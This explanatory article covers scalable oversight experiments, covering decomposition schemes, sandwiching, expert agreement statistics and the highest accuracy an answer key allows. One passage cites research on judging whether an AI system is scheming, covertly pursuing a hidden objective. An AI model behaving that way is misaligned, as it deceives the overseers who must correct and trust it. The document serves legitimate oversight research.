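# Expert disagreement and the highest accuracy an oversight experiment can show

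## Why oversight experiments rely on expert labels

An oversight experiment tests whether people, or weaker AI systems, can reach or check answers to questions that are too hard for them unaided. Researchers run such experiments because they expect AI systems to produce work that their supervisors cannot judge directly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

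At the end of an oversight experiment, someone has to decide which answers were right. Usually an expert or a panel of experts does this, and their labels become the answer key that the experimenter uses to score every answer. But experts disagree and are sometimes mistaken, so a low score may reflect a bad method, a bad key, or both.

### How a decomposition scheme works

Many of the methods being tested are decomposition schemes, which split a question into sub-questions, give them to different people or models to answer separately, and combine the answers. Researchers hope that someone who could not judge the whole question can still judge one small piece of it.

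The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an early test of the idea, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, on claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. One claim, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. An expert who had read the whole review split the claim into four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
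2. The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The expert attached short supporting quotations to each subclaim, and a second expert added quotations against it. Some participants each saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with the four subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all four were. At least four participants judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates into one figure per step. The main claim counted as true only if the figure for every step cleared a threshold.

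Here the error was in the step from the subclaims to the claim. The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the four subclaims shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The participants missed this gap. Ought could call it a mistake only because somebody had read the full review and knew what the reviewer meant.

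### Sandwiching

Arithmetic problems would make a poor test of oversight, even though their answers are beyond dispute. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, explains why using AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. The result of each game is a precise enough signal to train the program to its full strength, so nobody has to judge its moves. Cotra is interested in what she calls fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice, for which no simple automatic signal is adequate. Questions that no expert can answer are also unsuitable, because nobody could tell whether the oversight method had worked. The experiment therefore needs questions that experts can answer fairly well and non-experts cannot.

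Cotra calls experiments on such questions sandwiching. Researchers pick a model that is better at some task than one group of people but worse than another, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one of her examples, people who know only French or only English, perhaps with a dictionary, try to supervise a translation model as well as bilingual people would. One kind of help she lists is a decomposition scheme, which splits the problem up among many people. In the discussion under the post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should enter the training process, which leaves the experts to supply the answer key.

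Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure in which non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task well, and experts evaluate the result only afterward. The paper calls the experts' evaluation "an upper bound on the quality of supervision signal" that anyone can provide. When the experts' labels serve as the answer key, they also limit the score that a correct answerer can get.

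For their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues used the labels from two existing sets of multiple-choice questions instead of experts. MMLU is drawn largely from practice exams, and QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. On QuALITY, a five-minute limit made ordinary readers non-experts. People who could chat with an AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers excluded one participant on each task who did far better than the rest without help (84% against 57% on MMLU), because someone who already has the knowledge can't serve as a non-expert. They had no comparable check on the labels that replaced the experts, so the improvements measure agreement with answers somebody had written earlier.

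The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who ask a model for software they could not fully specify or check. It measures success by the gap between the model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision.

### What it means for the experts to be wrong

What it means for an expert to be wrong depends on whether the question is one of fact, one whose answer will become known later, or one of judgement.

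Whether a clinical trial used a placebo is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on whether experts find it. If an expert misses the sentence that describes the placebo, someone else can show the mistake by pointing to the sentence. Some facts are out of reach for any one expert. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that span several specialities, where a cardiologist may be able to say only that the patient does not have heart disease. Such an expert can reliably rule out an answer without knowing which answer is right.

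When a forecast is in question, "the experts were wrong" can mean that events went the other way, or that the forecast was a poor reading of the evidence available when they made it. A forecaster who put the chance of rain at 80% before a dry day may have made no mistake, and only a long run of forecasts can show whether 80% was a sensible figure. Because time will settle the question, the experimenter can use the outcome as the answer key instead of expert labels, but has to wait for it. The experimenter can avoid the wait by using research problems that scientists have already solved, but too recently for the answer to be in the model's training data, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The experimenter then knows the result, while the model has to work it out.

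Which of two products is better is a question of judgement, because facts bear on it but no hidden fact or later event settles it. An expert can still go wrong by overlooking a relevant fact, by applying a different standard from the one specified (such as price when the question was about safety), or by holding a view they would drop after hearing a colleague's reasons. If two experts have made none of these mistakes and still disagree, it is hard to see how either is wrong. But the answer key will include only one of their defensible answers, and the other will count as an error. People may also disagree about the standard itself. A commenter on Cotra's post observed that people broadly agree on how to judge medical advice, and doubted that experiments on such advice would capture the harder problem of building AI that does good things.

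Bowkis and colleagues arrange tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may differ. An answer key is unreliable when the task is fuzzy and human judgement on it is also systematically flawed. Fuzziness alone does not make a key unreliable. For example, nobody can write down exact criteria for recognising a bus in a picture, but people do it very well.

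### True, measured and key accuracy

Suppose an experimenter has 200 claims about what a set of documents shows. Five experts each read the documents and mark every claim "supported" or "not supported". Any two experts agree on 150 of the claims (75%) and disagree on the other 50. If each claim has a correct label, exactly one of the two is wrong on each of those 50.

Three quantities are easy to confuse in oversight experiments. True accuracy is the share of a scheme's answers that are correct. Measured accuracy is the share of its answers that match the answer key. Key accuracy is the share of labels in the key that are correct. The experimenter usually cannot observe true accuracy or key accuracy.

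Suppose the answer key consists of one expert's labels, which are right on 170 of the 200 claims, and a decomposition scheme is right on 180. These figures, and the overlap between the expert's mistakes and the scheme's, are invented for illustration.

| | Key right | Key wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme right | 155 | 25 | 180 |
| Scheme wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

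The scheme is right on 90% of the 200 claims, and the key is right on 85%. The scheme matches the key on the 155 claims where both are right and the 5 where both are wrong, because with only two labels, two wrong answers must be the same. Measured accuracy, the only figure the experimenter sees, is therefore 160 out of 200, or 80%. This is lower than the true accuracy of either the scheme or the key, even though the scheme is more accurate than the expert who supplied the key. The scheme loses credit for 25 claims that it got right and the expert got wrong, and gains credit for the 5 that both got wrong.

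### Where two early answer keys came from

Ought's experiments show how researchers have built answer keys in practice, though they are now dated. The 2020 experiment used only human participants and, as Owain Evans pointed out when he announced it, no machine learning. The later work mostly used text-davinci-002, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed.

In Ought's 2020 experiment, an expert read a review and wrote a claim that they thought was at least 90% likely to be either true or false, and their estimate became the label. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they counted as experts because they had read the whole text. Even if their estimates were perfectly calibrated, the 90% threshold would allow for about five wrong labels among the 49 claims that Ought analysed.

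Ought then reviewed the 21 cases in which the scheme and the expert disagreed at one setting of the rule for combining estimates. The scheme had rejected twelve claims that the expert had marked true, and Ought found the truth of five of them ambiguous. The scheme had accepted nine claims that the expert had marked false, and three of these turned out to be "not necessarily false". So the label was in doubt in eight of the 21 apparent errors, although in six of the eight Ought also listed other faults, such as steps that were too complex.

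Eight doubtful labels is a large number compared with the effect Ought was looking for. With the combining rule tuned after the fact, arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim scored 65%, and arguments with a layer of subclaims scored 69%, a difference of about two claims. Ought did not conclude that the extra layer helped, and these labels could hardly have supported that conclusion.

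Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, used language models to answer questions about scientific papers. To find out whether a trial used a placebo, they first asked the models which groups the trial compared, whether any looked like a placebo group, and whether participants could have told which group they were in. They separately asked whether each paragraph gave evidence of a placebo, then combined the answers. By repeatedly refining their method, they raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo, and from 53% to 70% at reporting how well participants adhered to the treatment.

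For both tasks, two workers from Surge, a data-labelling company, each wrote an answer they thought was correct. An Ought worker then reviewed both answers and decided on the final version, making substantial changes more often than not. The acknowledgements credit Étienne Fortier-Dubois with most of the gold standards, the paper's term for its answer keys. The team also corrected errors they happened to notice during evaluation. In effect, the key was largely one careful person's view. This probably did little harm for the placebo task, where the team found strong agreement among human raters. It is more of a concern for adherence, because Reppert and colleagues say those answers tend to be narrative and more subjective. Their statement that they "always have access to the correct answer" seems fair for the placebo task but too strong for adherence.

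### Sub-questions that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that experts will often still disagree after a scheme has cut a contested question into small pieces. Existing schemes assume that a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each sub-question. The paper's main example is an overall assessment of whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. One sub-question might be how much an experiment on a different model, built to study scheming, reveals about the new system. Experts can disagree about this smaller question for much the same reasons as the original, and a misjudgement there could invalidate the whole assessment.

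According to the paper, decomposition still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how far this holds for the research tasks it discusses is an open question. The paper also raises a separate difficulty. The answers to the pieces are often probabilities that rest on shared assumptions, and existing schemes have no satisfactory way to combine them.

Ought's data mildly support the argument. Its participants gave widely varying estimates for the same small step, even when the step was one subclaim and a few lines of quotation. But the participants were not experts, and Ought suspected that its instructions had been unclear.

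Bowkis and colleagues propose that future experiments use solved research problems, as well as tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for anyone else. For the latter, the specialist's evaluation would be treated as the truth. This is sandwiching again, and it is sound where specialists are reliable. But Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, where a whole panel could agree on the wrong label.

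## How to measure agreement within an expert panel

An experimenter usually can't see how accurate the answer key is, but can count how often the experts contradict one another. When experts contradict each other on a question of fact, at least one of them is wrong, so the rate of agreement limits how accurate the labels can be, and therefore how high a correct answerer can score. To measure agreement properly, the experimenter has to plan before labeling begins.

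### Collecting the labels

In the example of 200 claims, each of the five experts should label every claim alone, without seeing the other experts' labels or the answers of the scheme under test. They can first practise together on other claims and discuss the instructions wherever their labels differ. This discussion has to stop once the real labelling starts, because an expert who has heard a colleague's view may adopt it, and their two labels would then not be independent.

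Giving every item to every expert is expensive, so researchers often use fewer experts per item. HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating AI answers to health questions, includes 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. When those two disagree, nobody can tell whether most physicians would side with one of them or split evenly. With five experts, the experimenter can distinguish a claim with one dissenter from one that divides the panel three to two.

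Each expert should label some claims twice, to test how consistent they are. Suppose each expert relabels 40 of the 200 claims in a later session and gives 36 of them (90%) the same label as before. Two experts with identical views and this level of consistency would also agree with each other on about 90% of claims. The experts in the example agree on 75%, and the 15-point gap points to lasting differences between them. The second session should come late enough for the experts to have forgotten their first answers, or they will look more consistent than they are.

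Medical researchers have used this check for some time. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee prostheses, compared three readers with one another and their first readings with their second. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells.

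### Raw agreement and agreement by chance

Raw pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of experts who give an item the same label, averaged over the items. Five experts make ten pairs. All ten agree when the panel is unanimous, six agree when one expert dissents, and four agree when the panel splits three to two. An average of 75% over 200 claims could come from 75 unanimous claims and 125 with a lone dissenter, or from 115 unanimous claims, 5 with a lone dissenter and 80 that split three to two. Because the average doesn't distinguish these cases, the experimenter should also report the number of claims with each split.

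Two people who labelled the claims by tossing coins would agree on half of them. Most agreement coefficients try to subtract this kind of luck. Cohen's kappa does so for two experts:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert assigned labels at random but kept their own proportion of "supported" labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger panels, using the average pairwise agreement for Pₒ and calculating Pₑ from the proportions of each label across the whole panel.

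### The prevalence effect

For the same rate of raw agreement, kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two experts agree on 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%. If each calls half the claims supported, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If each calls 90% of the claims supported, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17.

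| | Labels split evenly | 90% "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 85 | 165 |
| Both say "not supported" | 85 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The low figure reflects something real, though statisticians often call this a paradox. In the right-hand column, each expert marked 20 claims "not supported", but they had only 5 of these in common. Random labelling would have produced about 2. These experts' labels would make a poor answer key for an experiment about catching unsupported claims, even though the experts agreed on 85% of all claims.

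The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which is less sensitive than kappa to a rare label. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for two labels is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of all labels that are "supported". *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this term can never exceed 0.5. The term shrinks as one label becomes more common. In the right-hand column it is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.67 / 0.82 = 0.82.

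AC1 also has a weakness, since it can be high even when experts agree only by chance. If the two experts ignored the documents and each called a random 90% of claims supported, they would agree on about 82% of the claims. Their kappa would correctly be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.78.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), a study of translated benchmarks, contains a real case of the prevalence effect. For each of five languages, three annotators decided whether each of 100 test questions was culturally sensitive. The annotators were native speakers and language professionals, not experts in the subjects of the questions. On the Danish questions, 277 of the 300 labels were "sensitive". Pairwise agreement was 0.89 and AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25. The annotators agreed on most questions, but rarely on which ones were not sensitive. One can work out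 from the published counts that all three chose the rare label for just two questions, while a single annotator chose it for 15 others.

The Norwegian annotators in the same study agreed less often, on 77% of pairs, but their kappa was higher, at 0.44, because their labels were more evenly mixed. A reader who compared the two panels by kappa alone would conclude that the Norwegian panel was more consistent.

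Specialists have not settled which correction is right. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, describe continuing disagreement about how to estimate chance agreement, and even about what the existing coefficients base their estimates on. It is sensible to report raw agreement, a kappa and AC1 together, with the underlying counts. In the running example, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.50 if the experts call half the claims supported. If they call 80% supported, kappa is 0.22 and AC1 is 0.63.

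### Choosing a coefficient

The choice depends mainly on what kind of labels the experts give and whether everyone labels everything.

| Labels | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Categories, from the same two experts on every item | Cohen's kappa |
| Categories, from three or more experts, with the same number of labels per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Labels missing for some items, or ratings on an ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
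| Categories, one of them rare | AC1 alongside kappa |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The experimenter chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so on a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing. When every expert gives every item a yes-or-no label, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa and has the same prevalence effect. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa. This is slightly wrong, because alpha pools the two annotators' labels when estimating chance, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate.

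The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items. The rest comes from differences in the experts' strictness and any other sources of disagreement. James lists six common versions. Some count a constant one-point difference between two experts as disagreement, while others measure only whether the experts' scores rise and fall together. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell which kind of agreement was measured.

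An ICC can describe one expert's scores or the average of several. If a single expert's ICC is r, the average of k experts has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is higher because individual quirks partly cancel. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel's average. Both figures are legitimate, but if one expert's labels serve as the answer key, the experimenter should quote the figure for one expert.

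Researchers often describe these numbers with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects to applying the scale to AI evaluation and proposes minimum alphas that rise with the stakes, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. This is an improvement, but a fixed minimum still penalises a panel whose items mostly have the same answer. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also points out that AC1 values cannot be interpreted on the kappa scale.

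Any agreement coefficient needs a margin of error. The 95% interval for the Danish kappa of 0.25 ran from −0.05 to 0.51, so 100 questions were too few to show whether the annotators did better than chance by that measure. Thellmann and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the questions at random, with repeats, thousands of times and recalculating kappa each time. Bootstrapping is safer than the older formula for the variance of Fleiss' kappa. Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* showed that this formula is invalid for confidence intervals, although common software packages used it. irrCAC, a free package for the R statistics language, calculates most of these coefficients from one table of labels.

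### What expert panels achieve

HealthBench provides the broadest data on agreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases, each of which pairs an AI answer with one criterion, such as whether the answer sought missing context. The 186 physicians marked cases "met" or "not met" and disagreed on 22.5% of them. Because 77% of the labels were "met", physicians would often agree by chance, and Fleiss' kappa works out to a little under 0.4.

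Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variance in the labels came from. Who the physician was explained 2.4% of it, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Which criterion they were applying explained 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was residual. (The 2.4% is also an intraclass correlation of a kind, but it measures differences between physicians, so a low value is good news. It isn't comparable with the usual ICC, which measures differences between items.)

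Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. That seems too strong. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also contains differences between answers on which the physicians agreed, such as when one answer met its criterion and another did not. Judging by the rate of disagreement, roughly 60% of the variance is between physicians judging the same case. That is still a lot, and almost nothing Borgohain and Mariathas tried could predict it. Medical specialty, the topic of the conversation and the text of the answer all helped little. They suggest that physicians' inconsistency with themselves might account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but this is a guess because no physician judged the same case twice.

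Psychiatrists agreed less on a harder task. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, after a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087, for how well the answer made clear the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. With all the factors pooled it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variance in scores came from differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled ICC to 0.525.

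Scores in this study depended heavily on which expert gave them. On the paper's "boundaries" factor, which covers an AI's limits, one psychiatrist averaged 3.82 and another 2.13. The stricter one scored 332 of the 360 answers as 2. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which means less agreement than expected by chance. This is partly arithmetical, because an expert who gives nearly every answer the same score leaves little variation for other experts to agree with. The prevalence effect takes this form in the ICC.

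Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics, including suicide. The difference was statistically significant but small, with an average deviation of 0.60 of a point for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The study had only three raters, who rated each answer once, so it could not measure how consistent each rater was with their own earlier ratings. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur in a carefully designed evaluation, and call for replication with other panels.

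Strictness mattered much more among the psychiatrists than among the HealthBench physicians, possibly because the psychiatrists' questions left more room for personal standards. The psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy on a scale, while the HealthBench physicians decided whether an answer met a specific criterion. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both kinds of question to the same experts, and the two panels also differed in size and subject.

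### Which disagreements better questions can remove

Missing information is the most promising target for reducing disagreement. For part of HealthBench, a separate group of physicians had already marked whether each conversation involved uncertainty that more information could reduce, only uncertainty inherent in the medicine, or no uncertainty. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with none, so the odds of disagreement (disagreements divided by agreements) were 2.55 times as high when the uncertainty was reducible. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases with only medical uncertainty, which was not detectably different from cases with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01).

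Hard medical questions didn't divide the physicians, who were judging whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians who are unsure of the right treatment can still agree that an answer admitted the uncertainty, so the result may not carry over to a panel that has to answer the medical question itself.

It also doesn't show how much disagreement an experimenter could remove. The uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody added the missing information and had the cases graded again, so the higher disagreement may partly reflect other features of those conversations. Still, the remedy is easy to try. In the example of 200 claims, the experimenter can give all five experts the same documents and ask them to note any assumptions they had to make beyond what the documents contained.

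Experts also disagree because they apply different standards to the same words. One expert may call a claim supported only if a document states it outright, while another accepts a reasonable inference. The experimenter can remove this disagreement by stating which standard applies. Rewording won't remove all disagreement, though. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with more value-laden language, but the wording explained only about 1% of the variation.

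A clearer question could have reduced the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries. In interviews, the strictest psychiatrist said that an answer earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A more lenient colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values, which more calibration would only hide. They are right that no rubric can prove whether an AI should always give the reminder, but the psychiatrists would probably have agreed almost every time on the factual question of whether a particular answer contains one. An experimenter could ask them that question, treat the value question separately, and state which standard the answer key follows.

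Experts sometimes overlook a sentence or change their minds from one week to the next. Better questions won't prevent these errors, so the experimenter needs repeated items, more time per claim or more experts.

### Why agreement does not show that the experts are right

Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 depend only on how the experts' labels compare with each other, so they can't distinguish accurate labels from inaccurate ones. Suppose the five experts' labels are right on 85% of the claims. If every "supported" label became "not supported" and vice versa, the labels would be right on only 15% of the claims. But each pair of experts would still agree on the same claims as before, so all four measures would be unchanged.

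Experts can agree for bad reasons. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. If the instructions told the experts to mark a claim "supported" whenever its main terms appeared in the documents, they would agree almost perfectly and get many claims wrong. So an experimenter who rewrites a question to reduce disagreement should check that the new version still tests what the experiment is about. Caban points out that raters who all see the same distorted evidence may agree about it completely. Shared mistakes like these raise measured agreement but make the answer key less accurate.

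## How to calculate the highest score a correct answerer can get

The experimenter can estimate each expert's accuracy from how often the experts agree, given a few assumptions about how they make mistakes. If one expert's labels are the answer key, that estimate is also the ceiling, which is the measured accuracy an always-correct answerer would get. For the experts who agree with one another on 75% of the 200 claims, the estimate is about 85%.

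### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every claim has one correct label, that each expert is right on the same share *a* of the claims, and that one expert's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two experts agree when both are right, which happens on a² of the claims, or, because there are only two labels, when both are wrong, which happens on (1 − a)². The agreement rate A is therefore:

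A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving this for a gives:

a = (1 ± √(2A − 1)) / 2

When A is 0.75, the square root is 0.707, so a is either 0.854 or 0.146. Both values give the same agreement rate, so the experimenter takes the higher one, assuming that experts do better than a coin toss.

A perfectly correct answerer matches an expert wherever the expert is right. Scored against one expert's labels, the answerer would match on about 171 of the 200 claims, or 85.4%. The other 29 answers would be marked wrong even though they are correct. An answer key that combines the votes of all five experts would usually be more accurate, which would raise the highest possible score.

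### How errors in the key shrink differences

Most schemes are wrong some of the time. Let t be the scheme's true accuracy and r the key accuracy. If the scheme's errors are independent of the key's, the two match when both are right or both are wrong, and measured accuracy m is:

m = tr + (1 − t)(1 − r)

The same formula can be written as m = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)t, so each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2r − 1 points of measured accuracy. With one expert's labels as the key, 2r − 1 is 0.707. A 10-point gain in true accuracy, from 80% to 90%, therefore raises measured accuracy by 7.1 points, from 71.2% to 78.3%.

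An improvement of 10 points means 20 more correct answers. The key is right on about 17 of those claims, so the scheme gains 17 matches. The key is wrong on the other 3 or so, and the scheme loses those matches because it no longer makes the same mistakes as the key. The net gain is about 14 matches, or 7 points.

When the key is one expert's labels, r equals a, so 2r − 1 equals √(2A − 1). The experimenter can therefore calculate both the ceiling and the shrinkage from the agreement rate.

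| Agreement between two experts | Ceiling against one expert | A true gain of 10 points appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.4% | 4.5 points |
| 70% | 81.6% | 6.3 points |
| 75% | 85.4% | 7.1 points |
| 80% | 88.7% | 7.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 8.9 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 9.5 points |

Smaller differences are harder to distinguish from luck, so an experiment with a poor key needs more questions.

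Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy, t = (m − 1 + r) / (2r − 1). With a key accuracy of 85.4%, a scheme measured at 82% would have a true accuracy of 95%. This result depends heavily on r. The same score would give a true accuracy of 98% if the key accuracy were 83%, and 93% if it were 87.5%. Dividing by 2r − 1, which is 0.707 here, also makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide. The corrected figure is worth reporting beside the measured one, along with the assumed key accuracy.

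### What happens when the assumptions fail

The assumption most likely to fail is that the experts make mistakes independently, and when it fails, the calculated ceiling is usually too high. When two experts disagree about a two-way label, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is half their disagreement rate plus the share of claims on which both are wrong. In the example, half the disagreement rate is 12.5%, and independent experts would both be wrong on 2.1% of claims, which gives the 14.6% error rate found above. If a misleading passage in the documents made them both wrong on 10% of claims, their error rate would be 22.5% and the ceiling would be 77.5%.

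This calculation also gives a limit that holds even if the experts' mistakes aren't independent. Two experts who agree on 75% of claims can't have an average accuracy above 87.5%. The estimate of 85.4% can therefore be at most about two points too low, but it can be far too high, so an experimenter who reports it should describe it as optimistic.

With five experts, the experimenter can partly check whether the experts' mistakes are independent. If they were, and each expert was right on 85.4% of claims, the panel would be unanimous on about 91 of the 200 claims, have a lone dissenter on 78 and split three to two on 31. If the real counts are 115, 5 and 80, as in one of the previous section's examples, the mistakes clearly cluster on some claims. The experimenter can't use this check to find claims on which all five experts make the same mistake, because the panel is unanimous on those claims,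 as it is on easy ones.

If the experts aren't equally accurate, the ceiling depends on whose labels form the key. For two experts with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the derivation becomes:

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2A − 1

If two experts agree on 75% of claims, one could be right on 95% of them and the other on 78%. The experimenter can't work out two accuracies from one agreement rate. Adding a third expert makes this possible if the experts' mistakes are independent, because there are then three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. In the running example, every pair agrees at the same rate, which is possible only if all five experts are equally accurate.

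The shrinkage formula assumes that the scheme's mistakes are independent of the key's. In general, measured accuracy is t + r − 1 plus twice the share of claims on which both are wrong. In the first section's table of invented figures, both were wrong on 5 claims instead of the 3 expected under independence, so the scheme scored 80% instead of 78%. A scheme that copied the expert would score 100% while being right on only 85.4% of claims. The ceiling applies only to a correct answerer, so other answerers can exceed it. If a scheme scores well above the ceiling, either it is repeating the key's mistakes or the experimenter has underestimated the key's accuracy. Repeated mistakes are a real risk when developers have trained a model on labels from the same experts.

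The shrinkage will also be worse than 0.707 if a scheme's improvements fall mostly on hard claims, where the key is least reliable. Suppose a better scheme gets 20 more claims right, and the key is right on only 60% of them. The scheme gains 12 matches with the key and loses 8, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 2. This matters especially for oversight experiments, because researchers hope decomposition will help most on hard questions.

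A rare label can make the ceiling almost useless. The two experts from the previous section agreed on 85% of claims and each called 90% of them supported. The formula gives a ceiling of 91.8%, but an answerer who marked every claim "supported" without opening a document would score 90%. If the assumptions hold, only about 4 of the 200 claims are really unsupported, and an expert who marks 20 claims "not supported" is wrong about 16 of them. The experimenter should then calculate separate ceilings for supported and unsupported claims.

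With more than two labels, two wrong experts can disagree with each other, so the same agreement rate implies slightly higher accuracy. If there are k labels and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the accuracy is:

a = (1 + √((k − 1)(kA − 1))) / k

For four labels and 75% agreement, this gives 86.2%. As the number of labels grows, it approaches √A, or 86.6%. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that the square root of the agreement rate is an upper limit on average expert accuracy for any number of labels, as long as one expert's being right never makes another less likely to be right. (Strictly, their proof also counts each expert's perfect agreement with themselves, which matters little for a large panel.)

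The agreement rate is an estimate. If two experts labelled 200 claims and agreed on 75%, the 95% interval for their agreement runs from about 69% to 81%, and the ceiling from about 81% to 89%. Having five experts label the claims narrows this range somewhat. The experimenter can find the interval by bootstrapping, as with kappa.

### Ceilings for ratings

When experts give scores instead of labels, researchers usually measure a scheme by how well its scores correlate with the experts'. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how noise in the scores weakens such a correlation, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Each expert's score is the true score plus an error unrelated to it. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores, and the correlation between true and observed scores is the square root of that share. For a predictor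 X:

correlation of X with observed scores = correlation of X with true scores × √reliability

Even a perfect predictor's expected correlation with the experts' scores can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one expert is 0.25, a quarter of the variance in that expert's scores reflects real differences between the items scored, and the highest expected correlation is √0.25 = 0.50.

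Averaging several experts' scores raises the ceiling. In the example, the errors have three times the variance of the true scores. Averaging five experts leaves the true-score variance unchanged but divides the error variance by five, to 0.6 times the true-score variance, so the average has a reliability of 1 / 1.6, or 0.625. The formula from the previous section, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), known as the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the same result. The square root of 0.625 is 0.79, so a perfect predictor would correlate 0.79 with the mean of five experts. Raising the ceiling to 0.90 would take thirteen experts.

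A correlation isn't affected by constant differences in strictness, so the experimenter should use a version of the ICC that isn't affected by them either. A version that counts these differences as disagreement will give a ceiling that is too low.

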